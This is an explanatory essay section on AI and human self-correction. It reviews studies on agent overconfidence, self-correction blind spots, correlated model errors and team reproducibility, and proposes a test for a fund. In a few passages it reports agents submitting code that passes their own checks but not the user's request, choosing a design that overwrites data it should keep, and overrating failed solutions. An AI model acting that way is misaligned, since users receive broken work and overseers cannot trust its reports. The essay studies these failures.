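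Models can be far more overconfident about long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
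|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, as a programmer normally would before calling it finished. Telling them to look for bugs, rather than to judge whether the solution was correct, reduced their overconfidence. The share of failed solutions that they rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

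GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence, however, fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so its reviews became less optimistic but no better at distinguishing them. Claude's confidence fell twice as much for bad solutions as for good ones, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance (*p* = .09). A manager who asks a model to review its own report should therefore ask what is wrong with the report, and should not treat lower confidence as proof that the review found an error.

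Training may help models predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a small agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. The agent learned to predict earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail.

### Finding an error without being told

It is hard to measure how many of their own errors people catch, because that requires a record of their first attempt before any checking. Panko's figures include only the errors left in finished spreadsheets, and the builders may have fixed many others or almost none. Good analysts may well catch their own errors, but there is no measured catch rate for analysts like the fund's. Panko's groups of three did much better than individuals, so a person working alone probably misses many errors that a group would catch or avoid.

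Researchers have measured self-correction more directly in models, and the early results were poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and their answers sometimes got worse.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether such failures come from a lack of knowledge. He put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. He defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

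1 − (accuracy after the model's own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake is its own rather than a user's. A model that recovers from 80% of users' mistakes and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 0.28/0.80). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. These models often failed to correct mistakes in their own text that they could correct in a user's.

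The blind spot seems to arise because developers train models mostly on polished answers, and hardly any of the examples show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and training one model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Llama-3.3-70B had a blind spot of 69% on school mathematics problems. A version with extra training on reasoning had a blind spot of −3%, meaning it was slightly better at correcting its own mistakes than a user's. The 64.5% figure therefore describes an older kind of model and does not apply to AI in general.

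A model with a blind spot can still correct most of its own mistakes. For example, a model that corrects 90% of a user's mistakes and 60% of its own has a blind spot of 33%. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of openly available models often recovered, including some not specially trained for long reasoning.

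Planted errors may be easier for a model to catch than real ones, because they do not come from its own misunderstanding. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their answers, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to catch at least this share, and possibly more, but the result suggests that presenting a model's own report as someone else's would leave most of the errors in place.

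Models may also correct an error without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and repeated it word for word as if it came from a user, a calculator or a stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, a significant increase in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93% when the claim appeared in a user's message, though each combination had only 30 problems.

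The change made models more likely to point out the error but not to get the final answer right, because they had often worked out the right answer anyway. A fund that keeps only the final debt figure would not be harmed if the model corrected an error without mentioning it, but the error could reappear if an analyst later copied a subtotal from the model's working.

### When a second look helps

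Asking a model to check its work can lead it to correct wrong answers but also to change right answers to wrong ones, so both need to be counted. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted both for five models, without outside feedback, in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They point out that some earlier reports of successful self-correction relied on telling the model which answers were wrong, which tests whether it can fix errors but not whether it can find them.

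The models corrected their mistakes best on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When they reviewed their answers to these puzzles, they removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On other reasoning and knowledge questions, they changed up to 13.25% from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, corrected 12.75% of its answers on one set of multiple-choice questions but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. The strongest models, from Google's Gemini Pro line, improved only slightly on most tests, perhaps because they already correct themselves while reasoning.

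As with a human checker, the risk of changing correct answers to wrong ones matters more when the model is already accurate. The fund can reduce that risk by giving the model something definite to check, such as whether the separate debts add up to the total on the balance sheet. There is no such test for whether an unusual lease counts as debt.

Programming has more checks of this kind than most work. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) explains that compilers report invalid code, tests reveal wrong behaviour, and records of each step show where a program failed. An agent with these tools, which the model in the 2016 statistics contest lacked, doesn't have to find every error unprompted.

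Tests catch only the errors they check for. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes agents that submit plausible code that passes their own checks but doesn't do what the user asked. If the fund's model is wrong about which leases to include, any test it writes will probably repeat the error.

### Repairing errors and not repeating them

Models are much better at fixing an error than at finding it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models could fix a mistake in their reasoning when shown where it was, but had trouble locating it themselves. Both sides of the dispute accept that people can also fix errors. An analyst who is told "you left out the aircraft leases" will usually add them, and a current model given the same comment and accounts probably would too.

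Avoiding repeated errors is harder for both models and people. People learn from practice, but the experienced spreadsheet builders in Panko's research still made errors. There is evidence that experienced analysts can improve, but not that they stop making the same kinds of mistake.

A correction in a conversation doesn't change the model itself, so it lasts only while its text is in that conversation or in notes and instructions the user gives the model later. Unless the fund adds a rule about aircraft leases to the standard instructions it gives the model on every run, next year's run may leave the leases out again, whereas a human analyst would probably remember the mistake.

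An agent reviewing its own work can repeat a bad choice it made earlier in the same task. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the agent may still hold the reason that led it to accept a flawed design, such as a belief that a weaker version of the requirement is good enough. In one example, an agent considered a correct design but chose one that could overwrite data it was supposed to keep, and its program failed 2 of 69 tests. When the researchers had it report the choice as an adviser before writing the code, it reconsidered, and its program passed all 69. This is only one example, but it fits the evidence that models judge a claim differently when it does not appear as their own.

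*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several leading models, but not all, learned from experience to be less overconfident and made better decisions as a result. The paper also found that several models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

### People, ChatGPT and errors in published research

Finding other people's errors is a different skill from finding one's own, but it is easier to test because researchers can know some errors beforehand. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science article, look for errors in its code or data, and propose extra checks.

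The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. Members of the 35 AI-led teams could not read the article or look at the data and code. They had to pass everything through ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
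| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the claims the article tested, such as a mistake in the main variable. The human-only teams reported 56 major errors, the AI-assisted teams 26, and the AI-led teams 8, although several teams could report the same error. The AI-led teams did not raise significantly more false alarms, so their main problem was missing errors.

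The AI-assisted teams' result is more worrying for the fund, which would probably let its analysts use a model in the same way. These teams could read the code as freely as the human-only teams, yet found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have relied too much on ChatGPT. But results varied widely among the human-only teams, and the gap was only just significant before adjustment for differences such as the event and the software (*p* = .049 before, .006 after).

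The experiment is strong evidence about ChatGPT as it was in 2024. The teams worked between February and November of that year with GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024). Newer agents can write and run code for much longer without help, and those in Kohler and colleagues' study rebuilt published analyses without seeing the original code. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to models current in December 2026.

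Brodeur and colleagues describe the AI-led result as a lower bound. The people in those teams could not use their own judgment and could use ChatGPT only through a chat window. The study therefore tested a restricted way of using an old model, and no team consisted of a model working alone.

### What human reviewers miss

The human-only teams found the most major errors, but they still missed most of the errors that the organisers already knew about. On average, the 103 teams missed 85% of these known errors. The study's regression estimates imply miss rates of about 78% for the human-only teams, 82% for the AI-assisted teams and 93% for the AI-led teams. The teams consisted of up to three trained researchers, who had access to the code.

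They also had to fit three tasks into one day, and they received co-authorship however well they did. A reviewer with a week and a reputation at stake might find much more. Still, the 78% figure is good reason to doubt the assumption that a qualified person will notice a serious coding error.

Peer review had also let these errors through. Every article came from a leading journal, so its authors had checked it and referees had approved it. This shows that several of the field's normal safeguards can fail on the same article. It doesn't give an error rate for peer review, because the organisers chose some of the articles for their known errors, and nobody counted the errors that referees had caught in other papers. The thousands of discrepancies that Schwartz and colleagues' model flagged in economics articles had also survived review, though many were minor.

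Cost is part of the reason. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of about $365 to reproduce a study from one of ten leading economics journals, and the American Economic Association spends about $750 per article to check data and code. Referees usually work from the text and tables, so they may see no sign of a mistake in the code.

AI is making this problem larger. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on topics in optimisation and physical science for several weeks, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They point out that publishing relies on authors checking their work before a referee sees it. When agents write faster than their users can read, the referee may be the first person to check the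 work.

### When two checkers miss the same error

A second check helps most when the second checker fails on different items. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of the errors. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error with probability *p*². If they tend to miss the same errors, the probability is higher:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is defined as the probability that both miss, minus the *p*² expected by chance, all divided by *p*(1 − *p*), and the formula follows from this definition. The table gives the results for two checkers who each miss 10% of errors.

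| Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second checker catches more than a third of the errors the first missed, but the pair misses over six times as many errors as two independent checkers would. If the correlation is 1, the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

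A weaker checker can therefore be the better choice. A second checker who misses 30% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce the share of errors missed from 10% to 3%. A more careful checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the first checker's would reduce it only to 6.4%.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

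The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of *ρ*, which depends on how often they are wrong together. But it does mean that comparing two models' answers is an unreliable way to find errors. Different answers alert the user to a problem, but when both models give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to mark others' answers overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it counted their mistakes as correct when it made the same ones.

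Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

Different models can also be overconfident about the same tasks. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether attempts at programming tasks would succeed before making them. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct, because they mostly predicted success and most attempts failed.

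A person may be a more independent checker, depending on the task. On Cash and colleagues' trivia questions, difficulty for people was only weakly related to difficulty for models, while most pairs of models had trouble with similar questions. On the sketches, people and ChatGPT had trouble with nearly the same drawings (a correlation of 0.87). The fund could test which pattern applies to its reports by having an analyst and a second model check the same ones and counting the errors that both miss.

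### A test of self-correction

To compare how often its analysts and the model catch their own mistakes, the fund would have to keep their first drafts. The analysts and one fixed version of the model would each record debt figures from a set of reports, hand in a copy, and then check their own work without hints. An auditor who knew the right figures would count the errors each side corrected and the correct figures it changed to wrong ones. The auditor would then point out the remaining errors, and a month later both sides would get similar reports, to see which mistakes they repeated. The model would receive whatever notes the fund would normally give it.

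The test would have to be large. At a 4% error rate, 500 figures would contain only about 20 errors, and an analyst who caught 10 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 27% to 73%. With 5,000 figures and 200 errors, catching half would narrow the range to 43–57%.

Critics who trust only known experts mostly assume that experts correct their own mistakes better than models do. They would lose half of their argument if the model corrected as large a share of its errors as the fund's best analyst did, changed no more correct figures to wrong ones, and repeated no more mistakes a month later. If the analyst caught half of her errors and the model caught a tenth, the critics would have measured evidence for their assumption.

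For people who compare models with the staff who do the work, the number of errors left after checking matters more than the share caught. If the errors are equally serious, a model that makes 2 and catches neither is better than an analyst who makes 8 and catches 5, because the analyst leaves 3. These people should change their minds if the model's first drafts had fewer errors than the staff's but its checked work had more.

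The objection to ranking would gain support if an analyst and the model missed far fewer errors when checking each other's work than when checking their own. It would lose support if a second copy of the model, in a fresh session, caught as many of the model's errors as the analyst did.
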